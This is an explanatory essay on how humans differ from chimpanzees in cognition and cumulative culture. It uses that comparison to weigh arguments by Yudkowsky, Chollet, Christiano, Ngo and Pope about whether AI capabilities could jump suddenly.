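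Researchers have argued longest about whether apes understand what others know and believe. In experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, a low-ranking chimpanzee saw someone hide food and could see whether a dominant rival was watching. It went for the food more often when the rival had not been watching. Partly because of such results, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello concluded in 2008 that, in a broad sense, the answer is "a definite yes" (quoted in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*). They thought chimpanzees understand a good deal about other minds, but probably not that others can believe something false.

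Later experiments suggest that apes may even understand false beliefs. In these experiments, an ape watches as an object is hidden in front of a person, then removed while the person isn't looking. When the person returns, the ape looks first at the hiding place, as if it expects the person to search there, although it knows the object is gone.

A sceptic can explain this without assuming that apes understand beliefs, because they could be using a simple rule that individuals search where they last saw something. Lancaster cites evidence that is harder to explain this way. Chimpanzees used their own experience to work out what another individual could know, and then anticipated what that individual would do. Even so, a five-year-old can do much more with beliefs than an ape's glance shows. The child can explain them, lie about them or make up a story in which two characters misunderstand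 each other.

Language also shows both continuity and a large difference. Trained apes can learn many symbols and combine several in a phrase, but Lancaster notes that none has produced sentences with one statement inside another, such as "she thinks that he hid the food". Apes also don't ask endless questions as children do. This could be called a difference of degree, because apes have the beginnings of communication, or of kind, because only people can build an unlimited number of thoughts from a limited set of words. Penn and colleagues themselves describe the break partly as one of degree, in how closely each species' mind approaches a system that manipulates symbols. Both sides can therefore agree on most of what apes do and still disagree about whether the difference is one of degree or kind.

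### What counts as a small difference

The number of DNA letters that differ between chimpanzees and humans is a poor measure of what those differences do, yet people who call the gap between the two species small usually mean the genetic difference. A single change from C to G gave the gene ARHGAP11B its effect on progenitors, while millions of letters of repetitive DNA may do almost nothing. Even 1.23 per cent of a genome of about 3 billion letters is tens of millions of letters, and nobody knows how many of them affect the mind; it could be a handful or many thousands.

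They may also mean that the change to the brain was simple. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation, which prolonged growth before birth, may have contributed to the human brain's size. Such a simple change can still have a large result, just as a baker can make three times as much bread from the same recipe by using more flour. The resulting brain is much larger and needs far more energy.

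It is also unclear how much of the difference in ability comes from the number of neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the human cortex, which found 10 to 25 billion, 14.7 to 32 billion and 7.2 to 14.4 billion neurons. In each study, some people had at least twice as many as others. Some of this variation may be measurement error, but two people whose counts differ twofold plainly don't differ in ability as much as a person and a chimpanzee, whose counts also differ twofold. How neurons connect, or what a person learns from others, must matter too.

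How much human and chimpanzee test scores differ depends on the test. At the age of two and a half, children score about the same as chimpanzees on physical problems but much higher on social ones. Apes score zero on tests of sentences inside sentences, so that difference can't be expressed as a ratio. An average across these tests would mean little, because it would depend on how many of each kind someone chose to include.

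All these measures compare only living species. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf argues in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) that the gap looks sharp because all our closer relatives than chimpanzees are extinct. If Neanderthals and the earlier species with brains between a chimpanzee's and ours were still alive, the total difference would be the same, but it might look like a series of modest steps. Comparing living apes and people can't show whether the change was gradual or sudden, because either would have left the same two species.

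## Did better brains or shared culture make the difference?

Humans have about twice as many neurons in the cortex as chimpanzees, but their achievements differ by far more. By 5,000 years ago, people lived in almost every land habitat outside Antarctica, while wild chimpanzees live only in tropical Africa.

One explanation is that individual people reason far better than chimpanzees. Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker have argued that people can settle almost anywhere because they understand cause and effect well enough to improvise tools, traps and medicines. The other explanation is cumulative culture, in which people became good enough at learning from one another for knowledge to build up, until everyone inherited far more than they could have invented. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich defend this view in *The cultural niche* (2011). They accept that the average person is probably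 smarter than the average chimpanzee but don't think this is enough to explain human success.

The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills let children learn what their group knows. This fits Herrmann's finding that young children beat apes on social tasks but not on physical ones.

If individual reasoning made most of the difference, intelligent adults should be able to work out how to live in an unfamiliar place, and better technology should have followed soon after the brain reached its modern form. If accumulated knowledge mattered more, newcomers should fail to survive in places where local people live well, technology should have kept changing long after the brain stopped changing, and a group that loses its experts should also lose their skills.

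### Explorers who starved where others lived well

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who wrote *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), has emphasized cases of explorers who got lost. In 1845, Sir John Franklin sailed in search of the Northwest Passage with two ships and enough food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, as Boyd recounts in *Culture*.

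The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for centuries. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter had to find one of its breathing holes under the snow, feel out the shape of the hole with a curved piece of antler, and hang a bit of down over the opening. When the down moved, he struck with a harpoon whose detachable head was tied to a line. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals, make skin clothing and manage dogs, and his crew survived.

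Franklin's expedition is an imperfect test because his 129 weakened men might have starved even with Netsilik skills. Boyd and his co-authors describe the region as unproductive even by Arctic standards, and its people lived in small groups.

Other cases don't have this problem. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian outback in 1861 after living partly on nardoo, a clover-like plant that destroys a vitamin in the body. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* explains that the local Yandruwandha people prepared nardoo in a way that made it safe, but the explorers ate it raw. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich, in *Cultural Evolution*, describe eight convicts who escaped into a Tasmanian forest in 1822 with a steel axe. Over three months, the only ways they found to feed themselves were stealing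 from the local people and eating one another.

These cases are good evidence that people can't reason their way to a foraging life in a few months or years. They don't show that reasoning was unimportant to whoever first made a harpoon or discovered how to prepare nardoo. The comparisons are also only between people, and a chimpanzee on King William Island would have died much sooner than Franklin's men.

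### What small groups forget

An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Visitors in the 1850s and 1860s found a people without kayaks, bows or fishing spears, whose snow houses lacked the long entrances that keep heat in. The Polar Inuit remembered these tools but couldn't make them. When a group from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population began to grow after decades of decline. Their new kayaks resembled Baffin Island kayaks rather than West Greenland ones.

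This is better evidence than the case of the lost explorers, because the same people in the same place had the tools, lost them and wanted them back. Nothing suggests that their ability to reason changed in that time.

Tasmania is the more famous case, and the more disputed. Its people's toolkit became simpler after rising seas cut the island off from the mainland at the end of the last ice age. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cumulative Culture* cites work by Henrich from 2004 that links such losses to changes in population. In his explanation, learners copy the best craftsman they know and usually do slightly worse, but occasionally do better. Suppose one learner in 1,000 does better. Among 5,000 learners, about five in each generation surpass their teachers, and others can then copy them. Among 200 learners, nobody surpasses their teacher in about four generations out of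 five, so the skill slowly gets worse.

Critics reply that the Tasmanians may have given up tools that were no longer worth making. This is hard to rule out thousands of years later, because nobody reintroduced the tools to see whether people wanted them.

Toolkits also depend on the environment. The Inuit of the central Arctic lived in small groups but made five-layered footwear and bows backed with woven sinew. Supporters of the population explanation can answer that the relevant population is everyone who exchanges ideas, including neighbouring groups. But archaeologists can rarely measure such contact, so the explanation is hard to test. People with few tools can also still know a lot. The convicts had a steel axe but starved in a place where Tasmanians, with their supposedly impoverished toolkit, had long found enough to eat.

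Experiments avoid some of these problems. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people design virtual tools on a computer. Groups produced more complex tools than any isolated person could in the same time, and they did best when they were large and only partly connected. Presumably, people who all see the same designs tend to copy the same one, while partly separate groups try different designs and can combine them later. A larger population can help, at least in the laboratory, but these results don't show what happened in Tasmania.

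### Modern bodies and old tools

According to the timeline in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012), early members of our species made much the same kinds of stone tool as Neanderthals 160,000 years ago. Elaborate, standardised toolkits with needles, drills and throwing sticks appeared between 45,000 and 35,000 years ago. Farming and industry came much later. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals that lack cultural learning.

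A delay of more than 100,000 years is hard to explain if better individual reasoning was enough. One possible explanation is that the brain kept changing while the skull stayed about the same size. The change in technology may also look more sudden than it was, because wood and hide rarely survive. Barbed bone points and shell ornaments appear in Africa 65,000 to 90,000 years ago, well before the elaborate toolkits.

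Changes in the brain don't explain the last 10,000 years of progress well, though. Populations that separated long before anyone farmed can all learn to farm, read and build engines, so their common ancestors probably already had the necessary abilities.

The delay is also a puzzle for the cultural explanation. If people were already such good learners 160,000 years ago, knowledge should have been building up all that time.

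### How a small difference can cross a threshold

A simple model shows how both the large effect and the delay could arise. Suppose that each generation adds one skill to its group's stock and passes on a fraction f of the skills it already has. A stock of S skills becomes fS + 1 in the next generation. It stops changing when the losses equal the one new skill, which happens at

S = 1/(1 − f)

The stock therefore settles at 2 skills if f is 0.5, at 10 if f is 0.9 and at 100 if f is 0.99, although people are equally inventive in all three cases. An improvement in learning also adds more skills when learning is already good. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a skill, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 50.

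This curve becomes very steep, but it has no sharp threshold, because the stock always settles somewhere. A threshold appears if old skills help people to find new ones, as when somebody fixes a stone point to a wooden shaft. Suppose that each generation also improves or combines old skills to produce new ones equal to 5 per cent of the existing stock. If f is below 0.95, the stock still settles. If f is above 0.95, the gains exceed the losses however large the stock becomes, and it grows without limit. The table compares two groups that start with no skills and differ only slightly in how well they learn:

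| Generations | Skills if f = 0.94 | Skills if f = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 64 |
| 100 | 63 | 170 |
| 500 | 99 | about 14,400 |

After 50 generations, or more than 1,000 years, the two groups would not look very different. After 500 generations, one would have about 145 times as many skills as the other. So a species could pass the threshold long before anyone could tell from its tools. The numbers are only illustrative, and real growth would run into limits, such as how much one person can learn in a lifetime.

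Lewis and Laland simulated a more detailed version, in which a group started with two of ten simple traits. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invented another simple trait, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. Complex culture developed only when losses made up half of these events or fewer, with a large jump as the share fell from 0.5 to 0.4. (This share is not the same as 1 − f in the simple model.) Lewis and Laland treat a low rate of loss as the result of faithful learning, which preserves a trait long enough for somebody to improve it.

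This threshold is partly arithmetic, because the stock of traits can't keep growing when more than half of all events are losses. But when Lewis and Laland varied each rate separately, loss still mattered most. Combining traits also mattered, while inventing simple traits from scratch had no significant effect. This last result is less surprising given that the group could invent only ten simple traits, though allowing 20 gave similar results.

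*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a simulation in which brains evolve as well. When most individuals already learn from others, large brains and social learning evolve together under a wide range of conditions, as long as copying fidelity is above 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When most begin by learning alone, fidelity has to be close to perfect, probably because careful copying is of little use until others know something worth copying. That difficulty could help explain why cumulative culture is rare, though the obstacle may be smaller in reality than in the simulation, because its designers deliberately made conditions hard for social learning.

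### What chimpanzees learn from one another

When Lewis and Laland published their model, nobody had measured how faithfully different species pass on what they know. The best evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on whether animals can build on one another's solutions. *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture*, a 2012 paper by Dean, Kendal and colleagues, describes an experiment with groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Each group got a puzzle box with three stages. The chimpanzees and monkeys got carrot for sliding a door, apple for pressing a button that let the door slide further, and grapes for then turning a dial. The children, aged three or four, got better stickers at each stage.

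| Tested | Time each group had | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 children | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |
| 33 chimpanzees | 30 hours | 4 | 1 |
| About 20 capuchins | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

The experimenters trained one chimpanzee in each of four more groups to demonstrate all three stages, but this hardly helped the other chimpanzees. The children told each other what to do, copied each other and gave away stickers 215 times. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave food to another. All 15 children who reached the last stage had been taught, had received a gift or had mostly copied what they saw, but none of this was true of seven of the eight children who solved nothing.

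Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity made the difference. They argued partly that a child's own cleverness can't explain why other children chose to help. But a keen child may spend more time at the box and so get more help as well as more practice. The children may also have had toys with buttons and dials at home. Most importantly, the experimenters tested the children only in groups, so the results don't show whether a child alone could have reached the last stage. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, a later paper co-written by one of the experimenters, calls the case "not closed".

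Some researchers think apes can't copy a technique at all. On this view, a chimpanzee may learn from others where to look for food but has to reinvent the method for getting it. Whatever members of a species could invent alone is called their "zone of latent solutions".

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. Their box worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in a hole and let the drawer go back. In three months, none of them managed it. The experimenters then trained one female in each group, and over the next two months 14 others learned the skill.

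Each of the 14 had seen the box solved at least nine times before succeeding, and the chimpanzees that had watched more often tended to learn sooner. This is good evidence that they learned from others something they had failed to invent. It is weaker evidence that they copied the technique, because watching may only have shown them that the ball and the drawer mattered. The second phase also differed from the first in that the box was at the edge of the enclosure and a person supplied the peanuts.

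One chimpanzee learned the solution after seeing it nine times, but another saw it 406 times and never learned it. None of the chimpanzees improved the method, so the experiment shows that they may have one ingredient of cumulative culture, but not that they accumulate improvements.

Wild chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts, and some use several tools to get honey or termites. The primatologist Christophe Boesch has argued that such techniques grew out of simpler ones that many groups share. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that this history is inferred from differences between groups rather than observed.

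In another field test, researchers left nuts and stones for wild chimpanzees that didn't crack nuts, and none learned to in more than a year. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees have to learn nut-cracking from others, but critics replied that these chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts. Captive apes have also invented nut-cracking without seeing it done.

Chimpanzees may have more trouble giving up old methods than learning new ones. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, only a few chimpanzees that had mastered a laborious way to open a box switched after seeing another chimpanzee use a quicker one. Most of those that had seen the quicker method switched once the experimenters made the old one much less efficient. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022), most three- to five-year-olds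 switched to a better method when they saw one. If chimpanzees usually keep a method that works, better copying alone would not give them cumulative culture.

### Culture needs brains too

Those who emphasise better brains mainly reply that cumulative culture itself requires unusual mental abilities. A learner has to notice what a teacher is attending to and trying to do, and language lets the teacher explain things that neither of them can see. *Beyond social learning* (2021) argues that culture depends as much on the ability to innovate as on the ability to pass things on. Derex and Boyd also found that reasoning was important to their participants' inventions.

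Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from apes that people have trained. They had access to human culture, but none has learned to build sentences as people do. The convicts in Tasmania show that having a human brain is not enough on its own either.

It is less clear how much people need to understand what they learn. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that long soaking and toasting make it safe, but that cyanide can do serious harm over time in amounts too small to taste. Somebody who trusted only their own judgement might well skip steps that seemed useless. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reports that people in a laboratory also made a wheel turn faster over several generations of participants without coming to understand the physics. But trial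 and error can go a long way with a wheel that has only a few parts to adjust, and it would not produce a satellite.

Faithful imitation may not always be necessary either. In *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, 700 people in 70 small groups built paper aeroplanes, and the groups had different opportunities to learn from one another. Their designs could improve even without some kinds of information that researchers had assumed were essential. But people can work out most of how to make a paper aeroplane by looking at a finished one, which isn't true of a medicine or a prepared root.

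Brains and culture may also have driven each other's evolution. Human ancestors were making hand axes by 1.8 million years ago, long before brains reached their present size. Chudek and colleagues report that educated adults today can't match expert work even with a finished tool to copy. Once such skills were worth learning, natural selection could favour brains that learned more of them, and those brains could then sustain a richer culture. If this is right, it may be impossible to say how much each contributed, just as one can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

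Nobody knows what started this process, or why it went so far only in our lineage. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* discusses whether teaching made cumulative culture possible or developed because there was already so much to learn. *The origins of human cumulative culture* puts more weight on the foraging way of life, in which people moved often and had relatives in many camps, so ideas could spread widely. Chudek and colleagues suggest that an increasingly variable climate made it more useful to learn from others, but many other species lived through the same changes.

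The size of the biological change is also unknown. In the simple model, raising f from 0.94 to 0.96 is enough to cross the threshold, and a slightly better memory or a little more patience with children might raise it that much. If our ancestors needed language to cross the threshold, the change in the brain may have been much larger.

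## Does the human–chimpanzee gap show that AI could jump?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees doesn't depend on which genes or habits made the difference. It depends on how hard evolution had to work to produce it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much more capable a mind becomes as more effort goes into improving it, and looked for the answer in human evolution. His argument runs roughly like this:

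1. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains under steady pressure, through small mutations and without foresight.
2. The practical power of the result rose enormously. People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't.
3. Later improvements didn't take much more evolutionary effort than earlier ones.
4. So minds don't get much harder to improve between the chimpanzee's level and ours, and nobody knows of a reason why they should just above ours.
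5. Engineers can plan ahead, so each improvement should be no harder for them than it was for natural selection.
6. An AI that improves itself can use each gain to find the next, whereas our ancestors couldn't redesign their own brains.
7. Therefore AI could pass through a similar stretch, and go beyond it, very quickly.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about effort. By the paper's figures, 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus*, an early upright relative of ours, and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and us. If minds became much harder to improve as they got better, the later interval should have been far longer. Yudkowsky concedes that the dates prove little by themselves, since nobody can measure how much intelligence each interval added. But he thinks brain sizes, tools and traces of campfires suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress.

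He also makes a mathematical argument. In a standard model, a mutation with a small reproductive advantage s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations. If the advantage had shrunk a hundredfold, the chance would be 0.06 per cent and the time about 87,500 generations, or more than 2 million years. Evolution would almost have stopped, and since it didn't, each improvement must still have given a substantial advantage.

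However, the model measures a mutation's benefit by the number of extra offspring it brings. If people competed for the cleverest mates, a mutation that made someone only slightly cleverer might have brought them many more children, and it would have spread fast without adding much ability. Yudkowsky accepts that we could then learn less about machines from the evolutionary record.

He finds further evidence in the growth of the brain, which uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19 per cent. If extra thinking had been of little use, natural selection should have favoured smaller brains that used less energy as brains became more efficient. Instead brains grew, so better "software" must have made extra brain tissue more useful.

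Yudkowsky thinks software accounts for most of the difference between us and chimpanzees, because selection can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced humans sooner if a bigger ape brain had been enough. Neuron counts suggest a larger role for size. If size explains most of the difference, its counterpart in AI is compute. Companies have tripled their training compute about 20 times since 2010, and most of those triplings brought nothing like the step from ape to human. If software explains most of it, the counterpart is a discovery, and nobody can plan when that will happen.

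Selection pressure on brains may not have been steady either. As our ancestors came to compete more through cunning than through strength, selection would have concentrated on intelligence, so the large gains may simply reflect strong selection. Yudkowsky thinks this probably happened, but he answers that it still leaves little room for steeply falling returns, because if returns had fallen steeply, mutations that raised intelligence would have stopped spreading. This defends only the claim that returns held up, which is more modest than the popular version of his argument, that a little selection produced a huge gain. The modest claim is enough for his argument because steady returns lead to accelerating progress once each gain speeds up the search for the next.

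The comparison with engineers is weaker, because something that was easy for evolution might still be hard for people. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless, while an engineer can picture the whole wheel before building it. But Yudkowsky also notes that engineers had not yet built a machine that fully reproduces itself, which bacteria do in minutes.

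### Does civilisation do the inventing?

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, argued against the whole idea in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He said that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. A clever person raised in the jungle would be "a hairless ape", he said, and a potential genius born 10,000 years ago would have had a small vocabulary and nothing to read. Even today, people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. Chollet concluded that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that no single AI will then be able to build something greater than itself, just as no single person can.

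Vinding makes a similar point in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Computer programs already do calculations that no engineer could do, and designers of new machines depend on them. So superhuman abilities have been helping to build better machines for a long time, and growth has continued without exploding.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asks why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't also show that humans can't far surpass chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's mind also depends on its upbringing and surroundings, and the cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket. Someone who knew only the range of chimpanzee talent might have concluded that no primate would ever reach the Moon. He argues that the range of human talent is an equally poor guide to what machines could do, since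 even the greatest geniuses had brains of ordinary human design and roughly ordinary size.

Chimpanzees also seem to gain little from our civilisation, since books and tools help only a mind that can use them. In the 2013 paper, an imagined speaker claims that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could pass skills directly from brain to brain. Nobody can test that, but the trained apes' failure to learn to build sentences is some evidence for it.

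This refutes the idea that brains don't matter, but Chollet could fall back on the narrower claim that humans can already use civilisation and chimpanzees mostly can't, whereas an AI would only use it better than we do. Whether AI could jump would then depend on how much better.

Yudkowsky's main example is Go, a board game that people have studied for many centuries. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself in three days to play far better than any human, without using any human games. No person could have reinvented all that people had learned about Go alone. This is evidence that a machine can overtake a civilisation's accumulated skill, but only in a field where a computer knows the rules exactly and can score millions of practice games. AI development doesn't allow such fast practice, because a developer can't test a million large training runs in three days.

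He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. This suggests that ordinary minds don't add up to an exceptional one, even in large numbers. Yet Kasparov had studied generations of other people's games, so he also illustrates Chollet's point.

Chollet is right that a single brain invents little from scratch, as the starving explorers found. But an AI system trains on much of what civilisation has written down, and it can use the same tools as other researchers. His argument works better against a fast explosion, because researchers often have to wait for equipment and experiments. Yudkowsky accepts that there would be some waiting, and suggests that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast, progress might be only 50 times as fast. That would still fit half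 a century of research into a year.

### What evolution was selecting for

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano accepted that humans can do far more than chimpanzees, but denied that we should expect the same leap from AI. He argued that natural selection didn't reward chimpanzees for science, technology or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have made them much better at those things could go unused for millions of years. When selection began to favour these abilities, they improved quickly.

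Something similar happens when a champion cyclist takes up speed skating. The cyclist may improve very quickly in the first winter because they already have strong legs and lungs. Someone who had trained as a skater from the beginning would not improve so suddenly.

On this view, AI developers resemble the skater because they try to make every system as useful as they can. If general ability is very valuable, they will give up some speed or money to get it early, so the first general systems will be weak. Christiano therefore expected usefulness to grow fairly smoothly, and slightly less powerful AI to change the world before very powerful AI arrived.

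Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later published a debate about the essay, in which Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage. He thinks the human case is more impressive because evolution wasn't selecting for general ability, yet brains that evolved to chip hand axes and outwit rivals could also build nuclear power plants. He argues that since evolution can add only so many genes in a few million years, some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must open up many fields at once. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of our brain "tech" but less than 10 per cent of our impact on the world. He adds that no ape can drive a car with only ten times as many accidents as a person.

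Both men could be right, because they are making different claims. Yudkowsky's reply is evidence that a small addition can have a huge effect. It doesn't show that developers will have a system as useless as a chimpanzee just before they find that addition. So far, AI has developed more as Christiano described, with agents becoming useful long before they were general. They complete nearly half of OpenAI's two- to four-hour research tasks on their own, although they can't yet run a research programme.

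In the debate, Yudkowsky called it "very plausibly true" that AI would first become general in a weak form. But he saw no reason why it would then take years to become powerful, since somebody could immediately give it 100 times as much compute, while a chimpanzee can't grow a brain 100 times as large.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, reduced Christiano's reasoning to two questions. Could simple changes have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture? And will AI developers keep finding the simple, powerful changes to their systems, or overlook some for years as evolution did?

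On chimpanzees, Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture, and estimated how likely each was to be the most important:

| Explanation | Ngo's estimate | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use until a species has other skills | 40% | Usefulness may rise abruptly |
| Culture would have been useful, but selection missed it | 45% | Developers could find it early and progress smoothly |
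| Cultural skills are complex and build on other skills | 15% | They may come quickly once the other skills exist |

The first explanation fits Lewis and Laland's finding that complex culture develops only once copying is faithful enough. Christiano's argument depends on the second. Selection might not favor language, even though it is useful, because the first animal to speak gains nothing if nobody understands it, and the first to listen risks being deceived. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite such problems, often starting among close relatives.

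The chimpanzee comparison doesn't clearly support either side. If simple changes would have been enough to make chimpanzees much more capable, then small changes can have very large effects, as Yudkowsky says. But developers who test for usefulness would then probably find those changes before their systems matched chimpanzees in other ways, as Christiano says.

Ngo doubts developers will find everything useful in time. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critical book *Perceptrons* (1969), and he suspects nobody would have predicted the value of culture before seeing it. A late discovery could also cause a larger jump than an early one. If a method works better with more compute, somebody who finds it after ten years of growth in compute will get all those extra gains at once. Gundlach found that newer training methods help large models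 more than small ones, which fits this possibility.

Many more people are looking for such methods now than in 1969, and a company that found a large, immediate gain would have a strong incentive to use it. But an idea that works only in combination with two others could go undiscovered for much longer.

Ngo put the chance that simple changes would have been enough at 50 per cent, and the chance that developers will keep pursuing such changes at 30 per cent. Christiano's defence works only if both are true, which has a 15 per cent chance if the two are independent. Yet Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He thought all these arguments were speculative and covered only a few of the relevant considerations, and he pointed out that Christiano's "slow" takeoff was already much faster than any mainstream view.

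### A door that opens only once

Ngo later found a different reason to doubt the comparison. In a published discussion with Yudkowsky, he said the argument from human evolution had once seemed fairly compelling to him, but after studying the details, he thought the leap came partly from a sharp cultural shift that AI training won't repeat.

Pope (2023) developed this objection at length in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, where "sharp left turn" means a sudden surge in an AI's abilities. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but most of it dies with them. The genes they pass on change only slightly from one generation to the next and carry almost nothing of what the parents learned. Culture let our ancestors pass on what they learned without relying on genes, so knowledge began to accumulate across generations.

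AI developers have never faced that bottleneck. Training changes a model directly, the result stays in a file, and the next model can learn from the same human writing as the last. So if the human leap came from removing the bottleneck, AI can't make a leap in the same way. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* makes a similar argument about sharing knowledge, which humans do and chimpanzees barely do, while an AI would only do it better than humans. Its author admits that this may underestimate how much difference better sharing could make.

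Critics have attacked both Pope's history and his conclusion. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of his account misleading about evolution. The chimpanzees in Zambia learned to use a box from one another, which shows that animals do pass on some of what they learn. If culture came in degrees, we still need to explain why it took off in only one lineage. The answer might involve the kind of mental threshold that Pope wants to avoid.

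*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one event in human history is no reason to discard all evidence from evolution about AI. That standard would rule out most historical comparisons. The objection is logically fair, but if Pope has correctly identified the cause of the human leap and AI lacks that cause, we lose the most relevant comparison.

The more interesting reply is that AI may have its own obstacle to overcome. What an AI agent works out during a task is usually lost when the task ends, unless the agent writes it down or its developer uses the record for training. A company would remove this obstacle if it could combine what a million copies learned each day and give it to all of them the next morning. Yudkowsky anticipated this in 2013, when he imagined thousands of Einsteins who could transfer complete skills to one another. He suggested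 that humans might be only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold of sharing knowledge.

In the simple model of culture, slightly better copying turned a stock of skills that had a limit into one that grew by about 1 per cent per generation in the long run. Perfect copying would raise the growth rate to 5 per cent, but this fivefold increase is a smaller change than the initial shift from limited to sustained growth.

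Yudkowsky considers a similar counterargument, that the first bit of sharing brings most of the benefit. He replies that the printing press only improved a kind of sharing people already had, yet seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did. This is suggestive, but trade, science and population were also growing in the centuries after printing began, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the press.

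For AI, the speed of sharing skills may matter more than the accuracy, because copying a model doesn't take a generation. If each round of sharing took a day, even 1 per cent growth per round would be explosive, doubling the stock of skills every 70 days. But copies can share a discovery only after one of them has made it. If each discovery needs a month-long experiment, instant sharing won't shorten the experiment.

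### One case, seen by the winners

As Yudkowsky acknowledges, the most impressive gains from better brains all come from one species, humans. Humans are also the ones drawing conclusions from those gains, and they compare themselves with chimpanzees because the result was so spectacular. This is like judging whether small investments pay off by studying only the world's richest company.

Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky explained in the reply to Chollet that MIRI published, shows how little we can learn from one case. If something has happened M times and failed to happen N times, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). With no evidence, this is one half. Suppose we want to know whether a modest improvement in a mind brings a huge gain in power. If we count only the human case, the chance rises to two-thirds. If we add four cases in which brains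 improved without such a gain, it falls to two-sevenths, or 29 per cent.

There is no agreed list of cases, but some obvious candidates count against a general rule that more neurons bring a jump in ability. The difference in cortical neurons between macaques and chimpanzees is proportionally larger than the one between chimpanzees and us, yet it made little difference on tests. The effect of an improvement therefore seems to depend on where in the progression it comes. We can't tell from the human case whether there is another point, above our level, where an improvement would bring a jump.

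Seeing only the winners could mislead us in another way. Human-level intelligence might be extraordinarily unlikely to evolve, but nobody is around to notice on the planets where it didn't. The short time it took here would then reflect luck rather than an easy step. Yudkowsky has a good answer, based on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Suppose many people each have five hours to open five locks, some of which usually take ten hours and others 100. Hardly anyone succeeds, but those who do will on average have spent about the same time on each hard lock, whether it usually takes ten hours or 100.

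Very unlikely steps in evolution should likewise be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, which is roughly 4 billion years long. The step from our common ancestor with chimpanzees to humans took about 6 million years. If there were five very unlikely steps in those 4 billion years, the chance that any particular one took 6 million years or less would be under 1 per cent. So the step to humans probably wasn't very unlikely, though the steps that led to animals with brains may have been.

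Yudkowsky's argument from the lack of competitors is less convincing. He notes that millions of species are poisonous and none dominates the others, and thinks other species should likewise have nearly caught up with us if returns on intelligence had fallen steeply. But several close relatives, all now extinct, lived alongside our ancestors, and one of them, the Neanderthals, had brains at least as large as ours. If the first species to build up enough culture drives out its rivals, it will end up alone whether returns on intelligence are rising or falling.

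### Large effects, sudden jumps and near dates

The gap between humans and chimpanzees is most useful as proof of what is possible, because one case is enough to show that a slightly better mind can achieve far more. The two species have almost the same genes and the same basic brain plan, yet humans have far more power over the world. An AI that is only a little better than its predecessor at building on earlier results might also eventually achieve vastly more.

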